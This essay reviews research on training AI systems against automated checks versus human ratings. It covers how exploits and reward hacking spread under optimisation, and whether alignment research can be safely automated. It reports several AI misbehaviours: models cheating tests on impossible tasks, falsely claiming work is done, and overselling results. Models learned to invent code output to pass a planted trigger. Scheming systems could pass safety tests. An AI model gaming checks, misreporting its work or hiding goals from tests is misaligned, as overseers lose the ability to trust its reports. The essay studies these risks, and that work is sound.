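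One recent result is evidence against running tests at all. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trained diffusion models, which write code by refining a whole draft instead of adding one token at a time. Replacing test results with static checks, which inspect code without running it, raised one model's HumanEval score from 53.9% to 67.1%, but the gain was less than one point on two other benchmarks. Almost every attempt at the hard problems had failed its tests, so the test-based reward stayed near zero. This supports Wei's fifth property more than it supports human ratings, because static checks don't depend on human opinion either.

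Developers can also show raters what a program does when it runs. *BigCodeArena* (2025) collected about 4,700 human votes on pieces of code and tested whether AI judges could predict the votes, with and without the program's output. The output did not always help, and one model's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 46.8% when it was included.

None of these experiments compares training a model to do research using human ratings with training it using experimental results. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, agents that run their own experiments and learn from the scores, come closer to the research setting. For now, the case for training AI researchers on experimental results instead of human ratings rests mostly on evidence that people's opinions predict outcomes poorly.

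### Whether the verifier measures the right thing

The case assumes that a better result on the verifier means better work. Wei includes this assumption in the fourth property on his list, low noise, which he defines as a close correlation between the check and the quality of the solution. That definition covers both random variation and systematic error, which repeated runs do not reduce. If a benchmark wrongly favours the worse of two ideas by one point, comparing six runs of each will lead to choosing the worse idea 96% of the time.

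The same assumption affects the studies of expert opinion. Wen, Si and colleagues counted a method as the winner if it did better on most of the benchmarks in a paper, however small the margin. An expert who chose the other method predicted wrongly, but may have been right about which idea other researchers would find more useful. Reviewers can also notice faults that tests miss.

Silver and Sutton's examples of grounded signals include exam results, profit and "likes", all of which can rise without the improvement people wanted. They propose a reward that changes over time, with users' satisfaction as the top-level goal and measured signals, such as heart rate or exam results, as the means of reaching it. This still relies on people's opinions to decide whether the measured signals are the right ones, and Silver and Sutton concede that it wouldn't guarantee that the system does what people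 want. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to their essay, disputes that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such agents follow human wishes.

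## The case that passing a check is not the same as doing the work

A verifier checks only part of what people want from a piece of work. Training and search push a generator toward whatever passes, so they improve the part that the verifier covers and put no direct pressure on the rest. For this reason, critics of the case for checkable outcomes can accept that a check is often more reliable than an opinion, but they expect it to become less reliable on hard problems and under heavy optimisation, when developers depend on it most.

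### Errors collect where the verifier doesn't look

One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list, and its original tests use only whole numbers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a program that passed these tests even though it turned decimals into whole numbers. The program failed a more thorough set of tests that included decimals.

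When developers use tests to select programs, they reject any program that fails on an input the tests cover, so any errors in the programs that pass must be on other inputs. Those errors are harder to find because the developers have already used the most convenient tool for finding them. Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, expresses the same concern.

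### Judging every output

Wei's verifier's law starts from the observation that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Critics respond that building a reliable verifier is much harder than producing one output that passes, because the verifier has to be right about every output that training or search might reach. For example, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no program can decide for every other program whether it will stop.

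A developer who inspects typical outputs can miss an *exploit*, a trick that passes the check without doing the work. If one attempt in 1,000 uses an exploit, a developer who inspects 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of seeing none.

The more candidates a search generates, the more likely it is to find an exploit that passes the check without doing the work. If an exploit occurs in one candidate in 10,000 and gets the highest possible score, it wins about 1% of searches with 100 candidates and 63% of searches with 10,000. Iyengar (2026) proves a general version of this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. As the number of candidates grows, the chance that the winner is correct approaches the share of correct work among candidates with the very highest scores, regardless of how well the verifier judges ordinary candidates.

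A developer can reject anything that isn't clearly right, for example by refusing a proof until it comes with a Lean version. Another AI system can also look for faults, and a programmer can usually confirm a security hole once someone points to the line. But confirming the faults a reviewer found doesn't show that there are no others.

### How much of the accepted work is good

As the example of 1,000 attempts at a programming problem showed, the same tests are less reliable on problems that the generator rarely solves. To calculate this for any verifier, let p be the share of attempts that are good, t the rate at which good work passes, and f the false-acceptance rate. Of all attempts, a share pt is good and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is bad and passes. Therefore

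share of accepted work that is good = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The table uses a verifier that accepts 95% of good work and 5% of bad work.

| Good attempts (p) | Accepted work that is good |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

When good work is rare, most of the work that passes a check can be bad, just as most positive results can be false in a test for a rare disease. For 95% of passing work to be good, the false-acceptance rate would have to fall to about 0.26% when one attempt in twenty is good, and to about 0.05% when one in a hundred is. A developer who measures a verifier on problems the generator often solves will therefore overestimate how often passing work is good on problems the generator rarely solves.

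### Drawing more attempts

A developer might hope to compensate by drawing attempts until one passes. This doesn't raise the share, because every new attempt has the same odds of being good if it passes. Iyengar gives the exact chance of submitting a correct answer after N attempts, when the system picks at random among those that passed:

chance of success = share × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that a single attempt passes. With one attempt in twenty correct and the same verifier as before, the results are:

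| Attempts | At least one is correct | System submits a correct answer | System submits a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| 10 | 40% | 32% | 32% |
| 50 | 92% | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 50% |

With few attempts, most failures happen because no candidate passes the verifier, so false acceptances reduce the chance of success only slightly. After four attempts, that chance is 16.5%, compared with 17.7% for a verifier that accepts no bad work. With many attempts, a correct answer is almost always among the candidates, but the system still submits a wrong one half the time.

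This ceiling limits how much repeated sampling can make up for a weak model. Stroebl and colleagues note that if a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's accepted attempts, no amount of sampling will let the weak model catch up. They found weak models for which this was true on HumanEval. They used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier and an extended set to determine which programs were correct.

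When a set of problems mixes easy and hard ones, programs accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It assumes that the generator solves 87% of attempts on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the set, and 13% of attempts on hard tasks, which make up the other 42%. It also assumes that the tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. In this model, 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. The share falls because most easy tasks have already produced a passing program, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones.

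In this model, if a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts, even if computing is free. When Stroebl and colleagues tested this on real samples from four language models, with a wrong program doing four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was never more than five. If wrong programs do no harm, more attempts never make the outcome worse.

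Adding a second verifier can raise the share of passing work that is good, which making more attempts can't do. If one attempt in twenty were good, and two verifiers each had the rates above and made independent errors, requiring work to pass both would raise that share from 50% to 95%. But running the same tests twice adds nothing, and different verifiers often make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

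### Random errors slow training down

The effect of a verifier's errors on training depends mainly on whether they are random or systematic. If they are random, every correct answer passes with the same probability t, and every wrong one with the same probability f. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which averages pt + (1 − p)f when a fraction p of the answers are correct. On average, correct answers then score (1 − p)(t − f) above the mean and wrong answers p(t − f) below it.

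A perfect verifier would put them (1 − p) above and p below. Random errors therefore multiply the signal by t − f but keep its direction, as long as good work passes more often than bad work. With rates of 95% and 5%, the signal keeps 90% of its strength. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the steps but not their direction.)

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model how verifier errors affect a whole training run. In their idealised model, accuracy reaches the same final level whenever t is greater than f, but a difference of 0.5 between them roughly doubles the time it takes. If f is greater than t, training makes the generator worse. They trained a small model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose when t was greater than f and fell when f was greater, as predicted. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement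 Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the two error rates to derive corrections, which improved training.

Real training runs tolerate random errors less consistently than the theory suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies, including one in which a Qwen model reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark after researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30%, even though t − f was still 0.4. Random errors can also lower final accuracy when the developer has a fixed budget, because they slow training and the run stops at an earlier point on the learning curve.

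### An exploit that always passes

Rad and colleagues assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. If one kind of wrong answer passes much more often than the others, training can reinforce that kind in particular.

A hypothetical generator answers correctly 5% of the time, and its correct answers pass the check 95% of the time. Another 0.1% of its answers are wrong but use an exploit that always passes, and its other wrong answers pass 5% of the time. Each training step multiplies an answer's probability by e raised to its average reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Rad and colleagues derive an update of this form for training that penalises large changes in the generator.

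Correct answers start out 50 times as common as the exploit. Each step multiplies the ratio of exploits to correct answers by e^(1 − 0.95) = e^0.05, so the exploit becomes more common after ln(50)/0.05 ≈ 78 steps.

| Step | Correct answers | Exploit | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 81% | 2% | 80% |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | 95% |
| 50 | 80% | 20% | 96% |
| 78 | 50% | 50% | 97% |
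| 100 | 25% | 75% | 99% |
| 150 | 3% | 97% | 99.9% |

The pass rate rises throughout, even as the share of correct answers falls from 97% to 3%, so a developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady progress. An initial audit would give little warning either, because the exploit raises the average false-acceptance rate at the start only from 5.0% to 5.1%.

The takeover depends on the verifier's false rejections as well as the exploit. If correct answers always passed, they and the exploit would grow at the same rate, and the exploit would level off at 2% of answers. If the exploit passed only 90% of the time, it would die out. The figure of 78 steps shouldn't be taken literally, because steps a tenth as large would take ten times as long. In Rad and colleagues' description of plain GRPO, a rare behaviour also spreads more slowly than here.

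### Planted errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of systematic errors by adding them to a verifier for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the correct answers to these sums, so they could compare the verifier's results with those answers throughout training. The two models they trained got about 20% of the sums right at the start and reached about 90% with an accurate verifier.

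| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Rises more slowly to a similar level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalls at a lower level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

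The models learned to avoid the rejected format, so false rejections only delayed them. With the verifier that accepted near misses, almost every attempt passed by about step 50, which left the models little to learn from.

The two trigger words had different effects because the models associated them with different behaviour. Starting an answer with "Certainly" doesn't interfere with arithmetic. But to include "python", the models wrote code for the sum and made up its output, since they couldn't run it. One such answer to the sum above was −33.054, but the correct answer is 79.637. Training rewarded this habit, and the models stopped doing the arithmetic.

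The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. When Egashira and colleagues changed the near-miss verifier to accept errors on only one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended worse. Gupta and Joshi similarly found in their wider review that the outcome depended more on whether the generator could exploit an error than on how often the error occurred.

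### The reply: keep the gap small

The argument so far assumes a fixed verifier and no other source of information. In practice, developers can hide some of the tests, repair the verifier when they find an exploit, and stop training when results on a held-out test get worse. In the worked example, a held-out test that detected the exploit would have shown accuracy peaking at 97% at step 10.

An accurate but resource-intensive check can also help if developers use it only occasionally. Suppose that every tenth step of the example used a check that passes all correct answers and rejects the exploit. Over ten steps, correct answers would earn 9 × 0.95 + 1 = 9.55 and the exploit would earn 9, so training would now favor correct answers. Using the accurate check at one step in every twenty would also be enough.

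Egashira and colleagues tried this with real training. Using the accurate verifier once every ten steps mostly prevented the stalls. The models usually kept the trigger words but learned to combine them with correct reasoning. For the "python" error, the same schedule only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the accurate verifier every second step. The remedy therefore works much better when a model can use the exploit and still do the task.

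Developers who use a verifier for search can also make it stricter. Even if only one attempt in twenty is good, 96% of accepted attempts would be good with a verifier that accepts half of good work and 0.1% of bad work. Search would need about 39 attempts for each one accepted, compared with 11 for the original verifier. Strictness is riskier in training. In the worked example, if correct answers passed only half the time and the exploit still always passed, the exploit would overtake correct answers after 8 steps instead of 78.

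The best evidence for the reply comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which examines naturally occurring errors in a widely used set of programming tests. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with a separate set (about a hundred per task), keeping everything else the same. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points, and nearly half of the apparent false acceptances were programs with real bugs.

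On held-out tasks, however, the model trained with the weaker tests was only 0.2 points worse, and the analysis suggests that a gap of more than 0.75 points is unlikely. False acceptances were as common in the first steps as later, and extending training from 400 to 800 steps did not make them more common. Training seems to have preserved mistakes the model already made rather than taught it to exploit the tests.

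One possible reason is that a buggy program that passes on one task is useless on the next, whereas "Certainly" works on every sum. Zhang's result may not carry over to an agent that can find a general exploit, such as altering the tests. Zhang limits the conclusion to small models, short tasks and short training runs.

Another part of the reply is that human ratings have the same flaw, since the acceptance formula applies to people as well as programs. In the reading experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, people accepted 41% of the wrong answers even before the model was trained on human approval. If one attempt in twenty is correct and such raters accept every correct answer, only 11% of the answers they accept would be correct. The earlier studies of approval and reward models found that optimising against such ratings makes this worse. People may notice faults that tests miss, which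 is a reason to add human inspection to a verifier but not to replace the verifier with ratings.

### Measurements that would decide the question

Both sides can agree that there is a gap between passing a check and doing the work, but it is an open question how the gap changes as optimisation increases. To find out, researchers would need to measure the share of accepted work that is actually good at several points in a long run, using an independent standard that plays no part in training or search, such as careful expert review or replication. A stable share on hard problems would favour the reply, while a falling share with a rising pass rate would favour the critics.

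These measurements have to use the generator's current outputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, and no study has directly measured how much such rates understate exploitation during training.

Testing whether repeated repair works requires a longer experiment, in which researchers train a generator until it finds an exploit, fix the verifier and continue training. If each new exploit takes more training to appear and displaces less of the generator's correct work than the last, repeated repair is working. If exploits keep appearing at the same rate but become harder for reviewers to recognise, the critics' concern would be justified even if each repair succeeds.

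To compare verifiers with human ratings, researchers could train the same generator on research tasks with each kind of reward and judge both versions by the independent standard.

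## The case that the most important research questions have no check

Some research questions have no independent standard of good work. Most of the debate about such questions concerns *alignment research*, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Some alignment researchers think no verifier can answer the field's decisive questions before the answers are needed.

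### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2023, Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's research on aligning superhuman AI. He said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, that his team wanted to train an AI to do alignment research at a roughly human level and then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence.

The next year, Leike proposed a distinction between research tasks that helps show where such a plan might have difficulty. *Crisp tasks* have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp. *Fuzzy tasks* have criteria that are harder to specify, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Deciding what a paper's results imply is fuzzy. Many tasks fall in between. In April 2026, Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote that most alignment research is "not very crisp"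 and takes research taste to evaluate. He gave this as the reason for having Anthropic's automated alignment researchers study how people can supervise such work.

A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Few people could write an exact rule for what counts as a bus in a photograph, but almost everyone recognises one. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines a narrower class of *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't help much with these tasks, because they tend to make the same mistake.

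Their historical example is the aether, an invisible medium through which nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The example also shows that a field can recover from bad judgement once someone finds a good experiment. Bowkis and colleagues agree, but say such correction works well in physics and less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. They think alignment is in a worse position than either field.

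### The argument step by step

The paper examines a plan that repeats with each generation of AI systems. Developers use today's AI agents to study how to make the next, more capable system safe. They combine the evidence into an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the new system is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the risk looks low enough, they deploy the system, and it joins the research on its successor.

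This could fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to make the next system safe. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They argue that a third failure remains even if no agent is scheming:

1. The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. A low number is worth nothing if the true risk is high.
2. Nobody can safely observe the true outcome. Developers can't put a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does.
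3. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, and *model organisms*, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw.
4. Someone has to judge what each proxy implies about the new system and combine the results into one estimate. No verifier exists for either task, and human judgement on both is systematically flawed.
5. Some errors therefore pass every review, and the developers deploy an unsafe system in the belief that it is safe.

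Calibration would be hard to check even with full information about which systems were scheming. Ratings are calibrated if about one in a hundred of the systems given a 1% risk turns out to be scheming. If 20 successive systems each get a 1% rating and the ratings are right, there is an 82% chance that none of them is scheming. If the true risk is 5% for each system, that chance is still 36%. Finding no scheming in 20 generations would therefore be only weak evidence that the ratings were right.

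Step 4 mixes crisp and fuzzy work. A program can compute that a detector flags 95% of the model organisms in a test set, but researchers have to judge whether the detector would respond the same way to a system that developed a hidden goal by itself. Research on AI capabilities has less of this problem because its target is usually something developers can measure directly, such as a benchmark score.

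One response is to study problems where results can be measured. In August 2026, Anthropic cited this argument as a reason to test automated research on failures that already have public benchmarks, such as deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Each result can then be scored without relying on fallible opinion, though people still had to judge that a deception benchmark represents honesty in general.

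Even if people made the final assessment, it would still depend on the agents' judgement. An agent that searches for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and how to read an ambiguous transcript. Leike answers that most such decisions matter little, and that people will keep reviewing the important results for some time. He concedes that researchers have made little progress in improving models' performance on fuzzy tasks.

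Bowkis and colleagues mention another task of this type, deciding which research directions deserve resources. This task is not specific to alignment. The expert panels that predicted which of two language-research methods would do better were right about half the time.

### Why AI-written research might be worse

Human research contains undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that those in AI-written research will be harder to find.

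They first argue that because developers train agents on human approval, the errors that remain are mostly the ones reviewers don't notice. Suppose a body of work contains 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. The reviewers find 55 errors and miss 45. Training on their verdicts then removes 40 of the obvious errors and 5 of the subtle ones. Reviewers now find 18 and miss 37. The number found fell by two-thirds but the number missed fell by less than a fifth, so anyone who judged the work by the errors found would be too confident. Missed errors still fell in this example, so the mechanism alone doesn't make AI-written research worse than human research. But in the reading experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, training on approval left accuracy almost unchanged and made people accept far more of the wrong answers.

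Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no person would make them. An agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so other leaks may be much harder to spot than a file name.

Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes, because they share weights and training data. When 73 teams of social scientists reached conflicting conclusions from the same data, readers could at least see that the answer was uncertain. If agents all made the same mistake, their results would agree and readers would have no such sign.

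The other two reasons are that agents can produce more papers than people have time to read carefully, and that people may not be able to follow the best arguments about superhuman systems. The second of these is the most speculative of the five reasons and applies to a later stage than the others.

Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own reports as evidence that models already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes similar behaviour from its author's experience, including systems that oversell their work or stop early and claim to be done, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. These failures show that current systems produce work that looks better than it is, but because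 people caught all of them, they are little evidence of how much such work gets past careful reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are easy to catch today.

One of their predictions is that if agents begin to invent the metrics they optimise, as people now do for them, a hidden flaw in one metric would affect every study that used it.

### Ten tests that agree

Even if each paper is sound, the combined estimate can be badly wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next system isn't scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how language models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may fail together.

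Suppose each of ten tests misses a scheming system 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, all ten miss it with probability 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests share a blind spot and all miss it, and that otherwise each test misses it independently 22.2% of the time. Each test still has a 30% miss rate overall, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222 = 0.3. But the chance that all ten miss is now just over 10%, about 17,000 times higher.

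The table shows how this affects a safety assessment, assuming that the assessor initially puts the risk that the system is scheming at 20% and that a safe system always passes.

| Tests passed | Remaining risk, independent misses | Remaining risk, 10% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.00015% | 2.4% |

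If the tests may have a blind spot, the risk never falls below 2.4%, however many tests of this kind the system passes. Adding tests of a different kind would help more than adding more of the same. A second batch with its own, unrelated 10% chance of a blind spot would lower the risk to about 0.25%.

Ten passes look the same in both columns, so the assessor can't tell from the results alone which column applies. Researchers can learn something by running all the tests on models with planted flaws and counting how often the tests miss the same flaw. They would then have to judge whether a planted flaw resembles a natural one, which is another fuzzy task.

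Checking the tests in pairs may not be enough either. If you toss two coins and record each result and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, yet any two determine the third. Groups of papers can depend on one another in the same way. The dependence can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, all the papers that had assumed this was impossible would lose their force at the same time.

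Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a method that safety engineers in other fields sometimes use, which is to draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on each other. The network covers only the dependencies that someone has thought of. An agent could instead pick a few key papers, which would leave less evidence to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

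### Carlsmith's middle position

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), also thinks that some alignment research is hard to evaluate, but he is more hopeful about the rest. He sorts research by how people can judge it. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether a metric improved. For "normal science", in which he includes mathematics, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. He argues that people have a good record of answering these questions because new experiments and formal reasoning keep correcting their mistakes. In "conceptual research", neither is available when people have to make the judgement, so they can only think and argue. His examples are philosophy and futurism, where disagreements persist for much longer.

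The division depends on how people can test an idea, not on how much thought it took. Carlsmith counts relativity as normal science, even though it was an enormous conceptual advance, because it made predictions and had a mathematical form.

Carlsmith puts a large share of alignment research in that category too. For example, researchers found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code made it misaligned in other ways. Anyone with a suitable model can repeat the experiment, vary it and test explanations of the result. He considers this kind of science unusually favourable, because researchers can inspect and alter a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed. The conceptual part of alignment research includes identifying threats, developing safety methods that nobody can test yet, and writing the overall case that a system is safe.

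Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to make the conceptual work easier to judge. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who don't notice them, and measure which kinds of AI assistance help. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reach the same results. They could also test a model's forecasts of events that happened after its training data ended. In each case, the researchers know an answer that the test subjects don't, so they have a verifier for the method of judging. They would still have to infer that a method that works on these questions also works on questions without known answers.

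How much this leaves unsolved depends on how much conceptual research the plan needs. Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will need a good deal of it. He is cautiously optimistic that an AI system able to do alignment research at the level of top human experts will not require major conceptual advances first. But he agrees that the safety case for that system would be partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Combining evidence in this way is one of the two hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call particularly important. The two essays mostly agree about which work is hard to check, but they differ more on whether people can manage the part that remains.

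### Objections to the division

Some readers of Carlsmith's essay disagreed with where he drew the line between conceptual research and ordinary science. One pointed out that ordinary science depends on conceptual thinking too, and gave an example from neuroscience. Some sources say that nerve cells reabsorb certain signalling chemicals in about 1 millisecond, while others say about 10. The commenter argued that the shorter time measures how fast the chemical leaves the gap between cells, and that researchers had wrongly assumed it left by reabsorption when most of it drifts away. Repeating the measurements would have confirmed both numbers without revealing that assumption.

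Carlsmith replied that his categories concern how people evaluate an idea once someone has proposed it. A researcher needs insight to suspect the assumption, but an experiment can then test the suspicion.

The commenter gave a stronger answer to this, which was that a person can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper is missing something, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith responded that the same is true of capabilities research, where nobody can verify that an AI system has suggested every useful idea. He said he was looking for reasons why alignment would be harder than other fields. The comparison seems fair for finding good ideas, since missing one only delays progress. It works less well for a safety assessment, because the conclusion depends on no flaw having been overlooked.

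Carlsmith also finds some reassurance in economic incentives. Companies want AI to do biology and business strategy, which involve fuzzy judgements too, so they will invest in solving the evaluation problem. Another commenter doubted that they need to. A company that hires a poor head of marketing eventually notices the lack of customers. Similarly, an owner could withdraw the money an AI system had made, spend a year checking for law-breaking or other problems, and only then reward the system. On this view, most industries can wait for the result instead of judging the work, and may get rich without developing anything that helps alignment. Carlsmith had partly anticipated this in the essay, noting that slow rewards provide few examples to train on. Carlsmith also accepted there that failures elsewhere may be less serious, because developers can try again after a failed training run. When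 a third reader argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, Carlsmith agreed that this was very possible and gave it as a reason to restrain capabilities development.

### What the argument depends on

Bowkis and colleagues make some claims about research in general and others about AI-written research, and not all of these claims depend on a failure being irreparable. The table separates them.

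| Step | Does it apply to human research? | Does it need failure to be uncorrectable? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can safely observe whether the next system is scheming | Yes | Yes |
| Researchers measure proxies instead | Yes | No, though after a correctable failure they could compare the proxies with what happened |
| People misjudge what the proxies imply and how they combine | Yes | No |
| Reviewers miss some of these errors | Yes | No |
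| Errors in AI-written research are harder to find | No | No |
| Nobody corrects the errors in time | Yes | Yes |

Only one step of the argument is specific to AI-written research, so the rest would also apply to a laboratory staffed only by people. The argument gives developers a reason to trust safety assessments less, whoever writes them. It doesn't establish that human research alone would be safer, because people work slowly and may have produced very little by the time a developer wants to deploy. The table leaves out one advantage of human researchers. Carlsmith notes that colleagues often have good evidence that a person is honestly trying to get the right answer, which makes that person's work easier to trust. Reports of models overselling their results suggest that developers can't yet assume the same of AI.

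The claim that failure can't be corrected matters more. Without it, alignment would resemble psychology, where mistakes can last for years and waste much work but later studies can still expose them. The claim is not true of present systems. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch and that the risk is low. For the argument to hold, the claim would have to become true of some later generation of systems capable of irreversible harm.

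Until then, developers can compare their assessments of each system with what it later does, and learn which proxies are reliable. The disagreement is therefore about whether those lessons will apply to the first system whose failure they couldn't repair. They are more likely to apply if capability increases in small steps between generations, but less likely if the system is scheming, because a system that hides its goals may do well on exactly the tests that worked on its predecessors.

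Part of the argument can be tested now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses its own agents to look for them. If reviewers found nearly all the errors, even subtle ones in how the papers fit together, step 4 would look much less worrying. A low detection rate would support the argument more strongly if the reviewers were also confident they had found everything.

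## What happens when AI researchers learn from experiment results

In three studies from 2026, AI systems proposed ideas for machine-learning research, ran them as experiments and used the results to choose what to try next. The studies test whether feedback from a measured score leads to better ideas, and two also test whether those ideas still work in other settings. They don't test how such systems handle loosely defined questions, because people had already reduced each problem to a score. In most of the experiments, the model's weights stayed fixed and the model learned only by reading earlier results. One experiment instead trained the model using the results as a reward, which worked less well.

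### From an idea to a score

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a research idea in plain English and returns a score. Its *implementer* prompts a language model to write the idea as changes to an existing program. It generates ten versions at once, allows up to two revisions of any version that doesn't fit the program, and keeps the first one that fits. The *scheduler* finds free processors for the new program, and the *worker* runs it and uploads the results and logs. The implementer doesn't check whether the code carries out the idea correctly, so a low score can result from a bad idea or a bad implementation.

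Si and colleagues gave the system two tasks. The post-training task was to improve a program that uses GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Each idea got the same training time, and its score was the best accuracy it reached on a validation set. The pre-training task came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a given validation loss in the least time. During the search, each idea got 25 minutes of training, and its score was 1/loss. They measured the time to reach the contest's target only for the best idea.

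During development, several ideas changed the model in ways that let it see the tokens it was supposed to predict. The final evaluator prevents this by revealing one token at a time.

When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the code for its own ideas, 84% of them ran on the post-training task and 90% on the pre-training task. When GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas, the shares fell to 42% and 78%. The feedback therefore depends on which model writes the code as well as on the idea.

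### What the search found

Each round of the search tested 50 post-training ideas or 80 pre-training ideas. After the first round, the language model wrote half of the new ideas by combining earlier ones that had beaten the starting program. The other half were meant to differ from all earlier ideas. Later rounds used a larger share of combinations. The table shows the best results within ten rounds.

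| Task | Starting program | Best idea from the search | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pre-training (time to reach the target) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The human result for post-training came from a graduate course at Stanford, where students worked on the same task with the same training time. The search's winning idea, from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was to remove two of GRPO's safeguards against large updates and then tune the settings. Its lead over the best student is too small to matter. The individual accuracies in the paper are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a validation set of 500 problems, so the lead would be three problems. The search also picked its winner from hundreds of ideas by their scores on those same problems.

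On pre-training, the best human entry was about nine times faster than the best idea from the search. Contestants had been improving on one another's entries since 2024. The implementer also struggled with complicated changes, such as low-level engineering to make the hardware run faster, which may explain part of the gap.

Si and colleagues tested whether the feedback helped by comparing three rounds of the search with simply asking GPT-5 for 80, 160 or 240 pre-training ideas and keeping the best. The two methods started about equal, but the search then did clearly better. This is good evidence that the model learned something from the results, though the comparison covers only one model and one task. Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas as the search went on, but GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet soon levelled off.

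### Why training favoured safe ideas

Si and colleagues then used the same scores as a reward to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, with GRPO. Each update on the pre-training task required running 128 ideas at once on 1,024 processors. An idea that failed to run got a reward of 0.

The average reward rose on both tasks, from 0.253 to 0.343 on post-training and from 0.194 to 0.246 on pre-training. The reward of the best idea in each round did not improve. By the end of the pre-training task, 119 of the 128 ideas were one of two simple tricks, up from 51 at the start. One trick replaces the model's normalisation layers with a different standard type, and the other averages copies of the model saved during training.

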